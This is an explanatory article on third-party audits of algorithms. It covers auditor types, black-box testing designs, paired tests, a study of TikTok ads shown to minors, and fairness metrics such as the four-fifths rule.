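# Third-party algorithm audits: scope, methods, and audits led by users

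## What is a third-party algorithm audit?

A third-party algorithm audit is a test of an AI product by people who neither built it nor work for its maker. One job applicant's experience shows why such audits are useful. Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen candidates with software from Workday, a supplier of human-resources systems, and that he got none of them. He cannot tell from his own rejections whether the software played any part in them, or whether it also turns away other people of his age or race.

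Mobley sued Workday. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed him to notify other applicants aged forty and over. It did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. Lawsuits like his are rare. Experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) say this is partly because applicants don't know when an employer uses AI.

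An audit has five parts: an auditor, a named target, a question or standard to hold the target to, evidence, and a finding. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition for its survey of 341 academic audit studies: an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Under this definition, a team inside the company counts as independent if it is separate enough from the engineers who built the system.

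An audit has to target a specific system. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies of hypothetical models that the researchers had trained themselves, and studies of fairness in the abstract. They did accept stand-ins, such as an audit of Proctorio, a program that monitors students during online exams, that examined the open-source software the product is built on. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court that the plaintiffs were challenging three features, that these came from two different companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them. Workday has an interest in making this argument, since it wants the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group, but the distinctions still matter to an auditor. "Workday's AI" is too vague to test, so an auditor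 would have to target a single feature as a particular employer has configured it.

The standard can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Without one, an audit can only describe what a system does. For example, an audit might show that a tool rates older applicants lower on average, but this becomes a finding only once someone has said how large a gap is too large. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, adopts Birhane and colleagues' definition and insists that an audit must go beyond measuring performance and make the audited organisation answer for the result. Otherwise it can become "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a poor system.

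### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines a first-party audit as one done by the company's own staff, a second-party audit as one done by a contractor, and a third-party audit as one done by people with no contractual relationship to the company.

In a first-party audit, Amazon reviewed its own hiring algorithm, found that it discriminated against women, and abandoned it. The case is unusual because it became public. Workday's assurance that it rigorously tests its own products is also a first-party claim. The best-known third-party audit is by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, which in 2016 analysed a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. The score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

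These labels can blur when the audited company pays for the audit. The academics Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. They presented the study at a peer-reviewed conference, and pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit". But pymetrics had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors, and many members of the conference's community objected in an open letter. By the contract test, this was a second-party audit. Its findings may still be correct, and the contract let the auditors read code that outsiders seldom see.

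Access also blurs these distinctions. In 2020 researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory released a browser extension that let Facebook users share the political ads they saw, and around 16,000 people installed it (KPBS, 2021). The team had no contract with Facebook but needed Facebook accounts, which the company disabled in August 2021. *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) gave Facebook's reasons: the extension broke the terms of service, it gathered data about people who had never installed it, and the researchers had declined a privacy-protected data set. Laura Edelson, a member of the team, replied in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Facebook boots NYU disinformation researchers off its platform* that they collected only ads and public material, whereas Clark described some of the data as not publicly viewable. Whichever account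 is right, Facebook could shut out third-party auditors without disputing their results.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines third-party audits differently, following the convention of older auditing trades. In those trades, a second-party audit is a customer's check on a supplier, and a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body that someone hires, usually to apply standards fixed in advance. Under this definition, the work of journalists and academics is "not conventionally considered" an audit. Birhane and colleagues instead use the terms internal and external auditors, a distinction also based on the contract.

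| Who does the testing | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Raji and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | First-party | First-party | Internal |
| A firm the company hires to audit it | Second-party | Third-party | Internal |
| Journalists or academics with no contract | Third-party | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | External |

Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote all three papers, so their differences reflect the field's unsettled terminology rather than a dispute between rival groups. The contract is a more useful test than the word "independent", which anyone can claim, because readers can find out who hired and paid the auditor.

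### What an outsider can see

An auditor without a contract usually has black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but can't see its code, data or internal workings. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party evaluations still work this way.

A query is one input that the auditor sends to record the response. Workday's Candidate Skills Match, for example, compares an application with a job posting and returns a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An auditor with black-box access could submit the same application twice, changing only the year of graduation, and compare the ratings. One pair proves little, so auditors send many. Mobley had less access than this. He sent in more than 100 applications but saw only the employers' decisions, because any ratings would have gone to the employers.

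Auditing social media platforms requires a different kind of query, because the input is user behaviour. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual procedure. The auditor sets a question, designs a user profile with a sequence of actions, and infers how the system works from its recommendations.

The year of graduation matters in the hiring example because it reveals the applicant's age. Age is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect, as are sex, race and religion. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors which protected classes they check, age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only ones that more than half said they check. Auditors leave out smaller groups partly for statistical reasons. The chief science officer of pymetrics told the researchers that sample size is a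 real problem for very small classes.

A system can disadvantage a group even if it receives no data on who belongs to that group. In June 2026, Claims Journal reported, a judge let stand a claim that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications. An auditor therefore needs to compare outcomes for people with and without disabilities, as well as check whether the application form asks about disability.

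### Benchmarks, red teams and impact assessments

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which many systems receive a score. It can run for years without measuring what an audit would. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition, but Raji and colleagues point out that it did not measure differences between demographic groups until after Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. When it did, it found error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. An auditor can use a benchmark if somebody ties the score to a product in use and states what result would be unacceptable.

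In a red-team exercise, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. One success proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary users run into it, or whether some groups do so more than others, which Mobley would need to know.

An impact assessment is broader and looser than most audits. It covers the effects that deploying a system may have on people and the trade-offs behind the decision to release it, and the organisation responsible for the system normally carries it out. But the two categories can overlap. Raji and colleagues cite the human rights impact assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation to conduct, as an example of a third-party audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues record arguments that impact assessments hold companies to account more effectively than audits, or that red teams should come first.

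### Who asks the question and who supplies the evidence

The party labels describe the auditor's relationship to the company. They don't specify who chose the audit's question or who gathered the evidence, and these vary independently.

Audits differ in who makes the decisions. In a user-led audit, people who use a system or are affected by it choose what to test and what to report. In a developer-led audit, the company chooses the questions and participants and decides how the results are used, even if outsiders do the testing. Audits by academics, journalists and regulators who set their own questions fall between the two.

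"Crowdsourced" describes how many people contribute to an audit. A crowdsourced audit combines observations or judgements from many volunteers or paid participants, whoever organises it. At the other end of the scale, a single auditor collects all the data.

The number of people who take part in an audit doesn't show who leads it. Audits of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm fell at two points on the first scale. Users first noticed on their own that the algorithm was biased, so they both chose the question and supplied the evidence. In 2021, Twitter released the code and ran a competition at DEF CON, a hacker convention, with cash prizes for people who could demonstrate bias or potential harm. This audit was crowdsourced but developer-led, because the public supplied the evidence and Twitter set the rules. The Ad Observatory was also crowdsourced, but neither users nor developers led it.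 Its 16,000 volunteers supplied data for a question that university researchers had chosen. If a tenants' association commissioned one statistician to test a screening tool, the audit would be user-led but not crowdsourced.

### From matched applicants to frontier AI companies

Algorithm audits use a method that is older than the software they examine. To detect discrimination, social scientists sent employers or landlords pairs of applicants who matched in every relevant respect except one, such as race, and compared the responses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly describes algorithm audits as experiments that control for other factors that might influence a decision.

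*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how, in 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying these studies to algorithms. Their designs ranged from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with a platform. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of platform studies still infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs rather than reading its code. ProPublica's analysis extended the approach to courts, and Gender Shades extended it to face recognition. Academic work accumulated quickly. A 2021 review by Jack Bandy covered 62 academic audits, and Birhane and colleagues found 341 for 2018 to 2022. The two searches used different criteria, so these counts can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

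By then auditing was also a business, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues mapped it. They identified 438 individuals at 189 organisations whose work involved audits or was directly relevant to them. They interviewed ten leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and 11 reported doing so as third parties. Of the auditors, 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. In the survey, they asked 43 people for a link to their audit process. Seven gave a link to documentation and four to results, and several of the others cited client confidentiality.

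These figures are the best available data on auditing in 2022, but they are incomplete. Most survey answers came from the United States, and the survey's findings about third-party auditors rest on about a dozen people. The scan also concentrated on professionals and did not systematically include community-based audits, so it provides little information about audits that users run.

In 2026, Brundage and colleagues used the word more broadly. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of what the most advanced AI developers claim about safety and security, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it. The audit covers the whole company rather than one product, including models that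 only its own staff use, the protection of its systems against theft, and how it makes decisions about safety. Discrimination, the original subject of audit studies, is no longer the main focus. The listed risks are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The largest departure is that Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in the definition itself, arguing that outsiders who work from public products can miss serious risks. Companies grant such access by contract, so the auditors they call third parties would be second parties to Costanza-Chock and colleagues and internal auditors to Birhane and colleagues. To secure by rules the independence that ProPublica had by default, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods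 when moving between audit work and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

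## How do outside auditors collect evidence?

Auditors without a contract must get their evidence from what a product shows the public. They usually choose a target and a question, decide what would count as a problem, design inputs, collect outputs, rule out other explanations, ask the company to respond, and then publish. They should decide what counts as a problem before they collect outputs, because someone who decides afterwards can nearly always find one.

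### From question to publication

Even a very small audit involves most of these steps. In 2019 Matt Tracy, a reporter at Gay City News, noticed that Google News often seemed to promote homophobic and transphobic articles. He studied its recommendations for five days and reported that Google was prioritising fringe anti-gay websites in results about LGBTQ news. Andy Lee Roth and avram anderson later did a follow-up study. Their guide for journalists without programming skills, the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *How to conduct a DIY algorithm audit* (2024), uses Tracy's report as an example.

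According to the guide, auditors should choose a question narrow enough to measure, about a system whose inputs they can change. "Is Google News biased?" is too broad, but an auditor could measure what share of the top ten stories for "gay rights" comes from websites hostile to gay people.

The auditor then needs a baseline, a description of what a normal or unbiased result would look like. One way to get it is to run the same searches on a second system. If a rival news service promotes the same websites, the cause may be what publishers put out that week rather than Google's ranking. According to *How to Investigate an Algorithm* (Broussard, 2023), the auditing consultancy ORCAA starts with two questions: What does it mean for this algorithm to work? How could it fail, and for whom? Auditors ask "for whom" because a system can look acceptable on average while one group suffers most of its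 errors.

Inputs should resemble what ordinary people would type. Small changes in wording can change the results, so the Reynolds Journalism Institute guide advises auditors to record why they chose each search term. Without that record, readers can't tell whether the auditor tried fifty terms and reported only the worst result. Auditors save each result with its position on the page, the search term, the date and the time. Saving more than seems necessary is useful because the page may change by the next day.

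Many things besides the algorithm's general behaviour can affect a result, including the auditor's location and browsing history. Auditors can remove some of these influences by logging out, clearing cookies and using a browser with no history. But few real users see a feed without any personalisation, so an auditor who wants to know what users actually see has to keep personalisation and use a comparison that accounts for it.

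Auditors normally ask the company to respond after they have collected the data. An audit of this kind works only if its subjects don't know about it, and a company that knew could change the product during the audit. Asking before publication still helps the auditor, because the company may point out a mistake or explain that the auditor caught a temporary experiment. The company may also fix the problem before anyone else can check it, which is another reason to keep good records. The published report's claims should stay close to what the auditor tested. Five days of Google News results are weak evidence about Google's other products, or about Google News a year later.

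### Five designs

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five ways to get the data. It begins with SABRE, an airline booking system that American Airlines owned and travel agents across the United States used. Agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and American ranked flights by criteria that favoured its own flights, even when those were longer and more expensive. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the companies that ran booking systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight each one had.

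That order made possible a code audit, in which researchers read the program itself. Reading the code can reveal the goals its designers set and expose faults that would be hard to spot from outside. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, cites an audit of DNA-analysis software in New York City, where an allegedly minor change to the code made the program discard a substantial amount of data and give less accurate results.

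The main weakness of a code audit is that a modern system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. Discrimination seldom appears as an explicit rule. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) explains that it can emerge from what a system learns in training, where a reader of the code won't find it. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and some of them fed it data to find out. Outsiders also rarely get all the code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* was based on only part of X's code, and its researchers kept a list of the dead ends they reached.

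A second design is to survey users about what they have seen. This is cheap, doesn't interfere with the platform, and can suggest what to investigate next. But people misremember, and they change their answers to look better. Sandvig and colleagues note that in other surveys, up to half of the answers to sensitive questions were wrong. A survey also can't establish causes. If poorer people report worse search results, the algorithm may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. Surveys also miss harms that people can't see. A survey of job applicants would not have helped Derek Mobley, because the applicants never saw the software's ratings.

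In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and saves what comes back. A journalist at The Atlantic used this method to discover that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 micro-genres. Scraping can also reveal discrimination. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney analysed 2,184 searches for people's names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. Scraping was the most common design among the discrimination audits in Bandy's review, used in 11 of the 21. Its main weakness is that a scraper doesn't behave like a user, so it may miss content the platform shows only to particular people. Scrapers also break when a website changes its layout, and can expose the auditor to legal risk.

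To deal with personalisation, auditors can use sock puppets, which are simulated users created by scripts. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), for example, compared the recommendations that each simulated user received. Because researchers control everything these accounts do, they can change one thing at a time, and they can study sensitive traits without asking anybody to reveal them. In a 2015 audit, simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse received different advertisements from Google, although Google's page listing a user's interests showed no sign of those visits.

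The weakness of audits that use fake accounts is that researchers have to invent how the users behave. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) gives the example of accounts that build up a history by watching only misinformation, which few people do. AI agents may imitate users better. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates an account's stated attributes from its behaviour, so that researchers can change a user's declared age or sex without changing the user's behaviour.

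Crowdsourced collection replaces the scripts with people. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five designs. They imagined paying people around the world small sums to run set searches and send in the results, or recruiting volunteers to do the same. Participants have real histories and know facts about themselves that no simulated account could supply. In a 2019 audit, 183 users checked what advertising data companies had recorded about them and judged 40% of it "not at all accurate". Studies of Instacart's grocery prices and of ride fares have also pooled data from many people. The main weakness is that the auditor can't choose who volunteers, and two volunteers who see different results will differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ.

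### How later surveys changed the list

Two surveys published in 2021 revised the five designs, Bandy's and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021).

| Sandvig and colleagues | Bandy | Ada Lovelace Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Code audit | Code audit |
| Survey of users | Left out | User survey |
| Scraping | Direct scrape | Scraping audit, API audit |
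| Sock puppets | Sock puppet, carrier puppet | Sock-puppet audit |
| Crowdsourced collection | Crowdsourcing | Crowd-sourced audit |

Bandy excluded studies of how people experience an algorithm because he wanted evidence about how the algorithm itself behaves. He also added the carrier puppet, a test that affects real users, unlike a simulated account that only scrolls through a feed. For example, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook and found that it reached fewer women than men, even though they had not targeted it by sex.

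The Ada Lovelace Institute made its addition because it was writing for regulators. An API is a channel a company provides for other people's programs to exchange data with its own. It is easier to use than a scraper, but the company decides what data it makes available. Unlike an academic, a regulator with the right powers could order a company to open a new API.

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms. They distinguished scraping from sock-puppet audits by whether the researchers had modelled a particular kind of user. The use of an automated browser no longer distinguishes them well, because researchers now often need one just to load a page. The audits concentrated on a few platforms, on Western countries and on English. That limits what the evidence can support, because the same algorithm will give different results in a country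 where it has different material to choose from.

The lists also classify some audits differently. Sandvig and colleagues would have put the Ad Observatory's browser extension under their second design, since they suggested such extensions to compensate for people's poor memories. But under the Ada Lovelace Institute's definition, it is a crowd-sourced audit.

### Paired tests

Auditors can collect data with any of these designs, but they need a comparison to turn the data into evidence of discrimination. The simplest comparison is a paired test, which uses two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute. If the outputs consistently differ, the cause must be that attribute or something the system associates with it.

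Some of the matched applicants in the original studies of employers and landlords were actors. Two actors always differ in more than race, and an actor who expects discrimination may provoke it. Written applications avoid both problems. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar résumés with Black-sounding names.

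The main flaw of the method is that a new name can change more than the applicant's apparent race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four language models what the names in its test signalled. All four identified the intended race every time, but one also read 93% of the Black-sounding names as lower in social status, while another, Qwen, read none of them that way. Some of the models also rated the Black-sounding names as the least familiar. If a model treats two applicants differently, the reason could be race, class or the rarity of a name, and it could vary from one model to the next.

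Names also signal age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models complete sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, gender had the largest effect, followed by age, the popularity of the name, and race. An auditor who compared a Black-sounding name from the 1990s with a white-sounding name from the 1950s could easily mistake an effect of age for an effect of race.

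Auditors can reduce the problem by using many names for each group and matching them for popularity and period. To isolate the effect of race, they would also have to hold perceived status constant. Even without that control, the result matters to an applicant called Lakisha, who loses the interview whichever association with her name caused it. But auditors should report the result as a difference between names and be more cautious about attributing it to race alone.

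The same difficulty affects other attributes. If an auditor makes an applicant look older by changing the year of graduation from 2015 to 1985, the application has thirty unexplained years. If the auditor fills them with jobs, the older applicant has more experience, and the two applications no longer match.

### Repeating the test on a language model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Suppose a model recommends an interview in 60% of runs, whatever the applicant's name. If an auditor ran each version of an application once, the two answers would differ 48% of the time, and in half of those cases the applicant with the Black-sounding name would do worse. That could look like discrimination even though the model ignored the name. The auditor therefore has to submit each version many times and compare how often each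 one is recommended for an interview.

Repeating a request helps account for random variation in the answers, but the wording of the request can also affect the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) surveys earlier tests of how models respond to different names. In one, which used 42 differently worded prompts, models gave their least favourable advice to people with names associated with Black women. In another, with more than 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. In a third, models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, but the pattern depended on the prompt.

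Vohra and Ravikiran then tried to replicate such findings in hiring, lending and medical triage. They registered their analysis in advance, which prevented them from picking the most striking comparisons afterwards. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking the model to rank applicants against each other, instead of rating them one at a time, affected the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did.

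The earlier studies used other prompts and tasks, so this doesn't refute them. But it does mean that an auditor should vary the wording of prompts and use the product's format. If an employer's software ranks candidates, for example, an auditor who asks the underlying model to rate them one at a time may reach the wrong conclusion about the software.

### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

*The DSA's Blind Spot* combines sock puppets with a paired test. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using their personal data to predict things such as their interests. But the Act counts a video as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it, so a video doesn't count if, for example, a make-up company pays an influencer directly. Researchers at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava tested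 whether TikTok obeyed the ban, and whether it matched these other commercial videos to minors' interests.

In one audit of TikTok, the auditors created four pairs of automated accounts. Each pair had one account posing as a minor aged 16 or 17 and one posing as an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same sex and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The small age gap made generational differences in taste a less likely explanation for the results. All the accounts used TikTok's desktop website through German internet addresses. The only sign of age they gave TikTok was a date of birth at registration.

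On its first day, each account signaled its interest by searching for terms such as "skincare" and engaging with the videos that a language model judged relevant. It watched those videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, stopping once it had watched 25 relevant videos or considered 51 videos in total. Then, for ten days in December 2025, it scrolled through its main feed for an hour a day, engaging with relevant videos and skipping the rest. The two accounts in a pair always ran at the same time.

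A second AI model examined three frames from each video and sorted the videos into four groups. Formal ads carried TikTok's own "Ad" or "Sponsored" label. Disclosed ads carried a label that the creator had switched on. Undisclosed ads had no label but showed signs of commercial intent, such as a discount code. The remaining videos were not ads. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's grouping in 90.3% and 88.5% of cases. They dropped the politics pair because its feeds had drifted into AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which the model classified poorly.

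The six remaining accounts saw 7,095 videos, including 1,346 ads.

| Account | Videos | Formal ads | Disclosed and undisclosed ads | Share of these matching the account's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, aged 16 | 651 | 21 | 148 | 92% |
| Beauty, aged 21 | 1,088 | 6 | 240 | 64% |
| Fitness, aged 17 | 876 | 0 | 45 | 89% |
| Fitness, aged 20 | 2,341 | 301 | 233 | 92% |
| Gaming, aged 16 | 868 | 7 | 44 | 93% |
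| Gaming, aged 21 | 1,271 | 208 | 93 | 88% |

Ads made up about 5% and 6% of the videos seen by the minors interested in fitness and gaming, compared with 23% and 24% for their adult counterparts. The minor interested in beauty saw slightly more ads than her adult counterpart. The three minors saw only 28 formal ads between them, while the adults saw 515. But the minors also saw 237 disclosed and undisclosed ads. Creators had labelled only 14 of these, and 217 matched the account's interest.

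Some topics are common across TikTok, so the researchers took the share of each account's ads that matched its interest and subtracted the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. Among the disclosed and undisclosed ads, 91.9% of those shown to the minor's account interested in beauty were about beauty, compared with 5.6% of those shown to the other two minors' accounts, a difference of 86.3 percentage points. The differences for fitness and gaming were 83.7 and 93.2 points. For formal ads, which TikTok may legally target at adults, the differences among adult accounts were only 10.4 to 16.4 points.

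The researchers conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on formal ads, but that minors still received commercial videos matched to their interests. The evidence for compliance is weaker, because it rests on 28 ads and one of the three minors received none. The minor interested in gaming received seven formal ads, three of them about gaming. This was a statistically significant difference from the baseline, but seven ads are too few to support a conclusion either way.

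The large differences between accounts are good evidence that TikTok's recommendations match commercial videos to minors' interests, which is enough for the researchers' legal argument. But they don't show that TikTok singles out commercial videos for targeting. The accounts liked and bookmarked every relevant video they came across, so their feeds would have filled with videos on that subject whether or not anyone had paid for them, and the researchers didn't compare each account's ads with its ordinary videos. Because there was only one account for each combination of age and interest, nobody can tell how much two identical accounts would have differed by chance.

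The simulated accounts also had limits. Each had one interest and one day of history when data collection began, whereas real teenagers have several interests and often years of history. The accounts couldn't show how a 16-year-old responds to undisclosed ads, or what TikTok shows to children who lie about their age. They also couldn't establish who had paid for an undisclosed ad, because the researchers used an AI model to infer commercial purpose from what was on the screen. The researchers tested three topics in one country. They consider their findings generalisable to other topics and locations, which may be right, but the study didn't test this.

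### Testing a part and testing the whole

The TikTok researchers tested a finished product. Many audits test only one component, usually the AI model, and can miss faults that arise only when the parts work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare this with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering the resulting errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this lack of training.

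Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examined how parts fit together, and found 58. They distinguish three places where parts can fail to work together. Inside one AI system at a hospital, for example, the link that carries patient records to a diagnostic model may garble their format, so that a model that did well on clean test data makes mistakes in use. Between the system and its surroundings, doctors may misread or ignore its recommendations. Between two AI systems, a language model may leave something out of a patient's summary that a second model needs to predict the patient's risk.

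Even these 58 documents often relied on testing the model. Some, including an audit of melanoma-detection software, equated the model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system. Only 10.3% assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible, and 6.9% whether it was clear who had authority over decisions. Nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit method rather than applying an existing one, so the review shows more clearly that there is a gap than how to fill it.

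Outside auditors face a trade-off in choosing what to test. An auditor can run thousands of paired tests on the language model behind a hiring tool, but will miss the employer's settings and what the recruiter does with the ratings. Submitting applications to the employer tests everything together, but the auditor may then be unable to tell which part caused a difference. Tracing a fault through the whole chain requires information from every company involved. Nearly three-quarters of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed took an internal approach, and only about a quarter involved outside suppliers. When one company had built its product on another's general-purpose model, the two rarely worked together to trace how the parts connected.

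## How do auditors measure errors and unfairness?

Auditors need to reduce a system's outputs to a few numbers that they can compare with a standard. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 50% of the applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B. This example can show how the common measures work and how their results can conflict.

### The gap and the ratio

The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of receiving a given decision. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a difference between two probabilities:

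gap = P(accepted | group A) − P(accepted | group B) = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

The vertical bar means "given that the applicant belongs to". The gap here is 10 percentage points, and a gap of zero would mean parity.

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Auditors can calculate both measures without knowing who deserved to be accepted, so black-box access is enough.

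The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can give very different impressions of the same tool. If a tool accepts 5% of group A and 4% of group B, the difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.8. If it accepts 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio of 0.92 looks mild, but the tool rejects members of group B five times as often. Auditors should therefore publish the selection rates themselves, so that readers can work out either measure.

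### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally don't if it is greater. The invented tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, a case the wording doesn't cover.

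A result below the four-fifths line leads to further inquiry. An employer can keep using a procedure that has an adverse impact if it validates the procedure, for example with data showing that scores predict job performance. Under the guidelines, the agencies also look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If that shows no adverse impact, they usually won't examine the separate steps. A screening tool could therefore reject far more members of group B without being examined, as long as later interviews made up the difference. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so the four-fifths rule wouldn't settle Derek Mobley's claim of age discrimination against Workday.

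In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC discussed how these requirements might apply to hiring tools that use AI. The Justice Department later rejected the guidelines altogether. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. It also argues that nearly every hiring process affects some group worse than another, so employers who can be liable for a gap alone will make decisions by race to avoid one. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination.

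The argument for looking at outcomes goes back to a 1971 case, Griggs v. Duke Power. The employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that the employer's lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the requirements. Congress wrote this kind of liability into law in 1991. The law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* points out that neither the Justice Department's opinion nor the loss of the guidelines would abolish it.

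According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, had already advised employers to keep doing adverse-impact analysis, and the Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. Auditors can still calculate impact ratios, which New York City's rules for hiring tools also use. But an auditor who picks 0.8 as the standard now has to justify it without relying on the federal guidelines.

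### Counting mistakes

The gap and the ratio compare decisions but don't show whether those decisions were right. To measure errors, an auditor also needs to know what the right decisions would have been. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the auditor learns which of them could do the job. Accepting someone who can't do it is a false positive, and rejecting someone who can is a false negative. Correct acceptances are true positives, and correct rejections are true negatives.

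| Count or measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified, accepted | 400 | 320 |
| False positives (FP): unqualified, accepted | 100 | 80 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified, rejected | 100 | 120 |
| True negatives (TN): unqualified, rejected | 400 | 480 |
| Selection rate: (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy: (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified share of those accepted: TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
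| Qualified share of those rejected: FN ÷ (FN + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate: FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 20% | 14% |
| False negative rate: FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 20% | 27% |

The tool is right 80% of the time in both groups, so it passes a comparison of accuracy by group. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together. The tool turns away 27% of qualified applicants from group B, compared with 20% of those from group A.

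The tool also passes a test of calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score turn out to be qualified equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(qualified | score s, group A) = P(qualified | score s, group B), for every score s

A stricter version also requires the score to match the frequency, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. The invented tool has only two scores, accept and reject. Its decisions mean the same thing in both groups, because in each group 80% of the people it accepts and 20% of the people it rejects are qualified.

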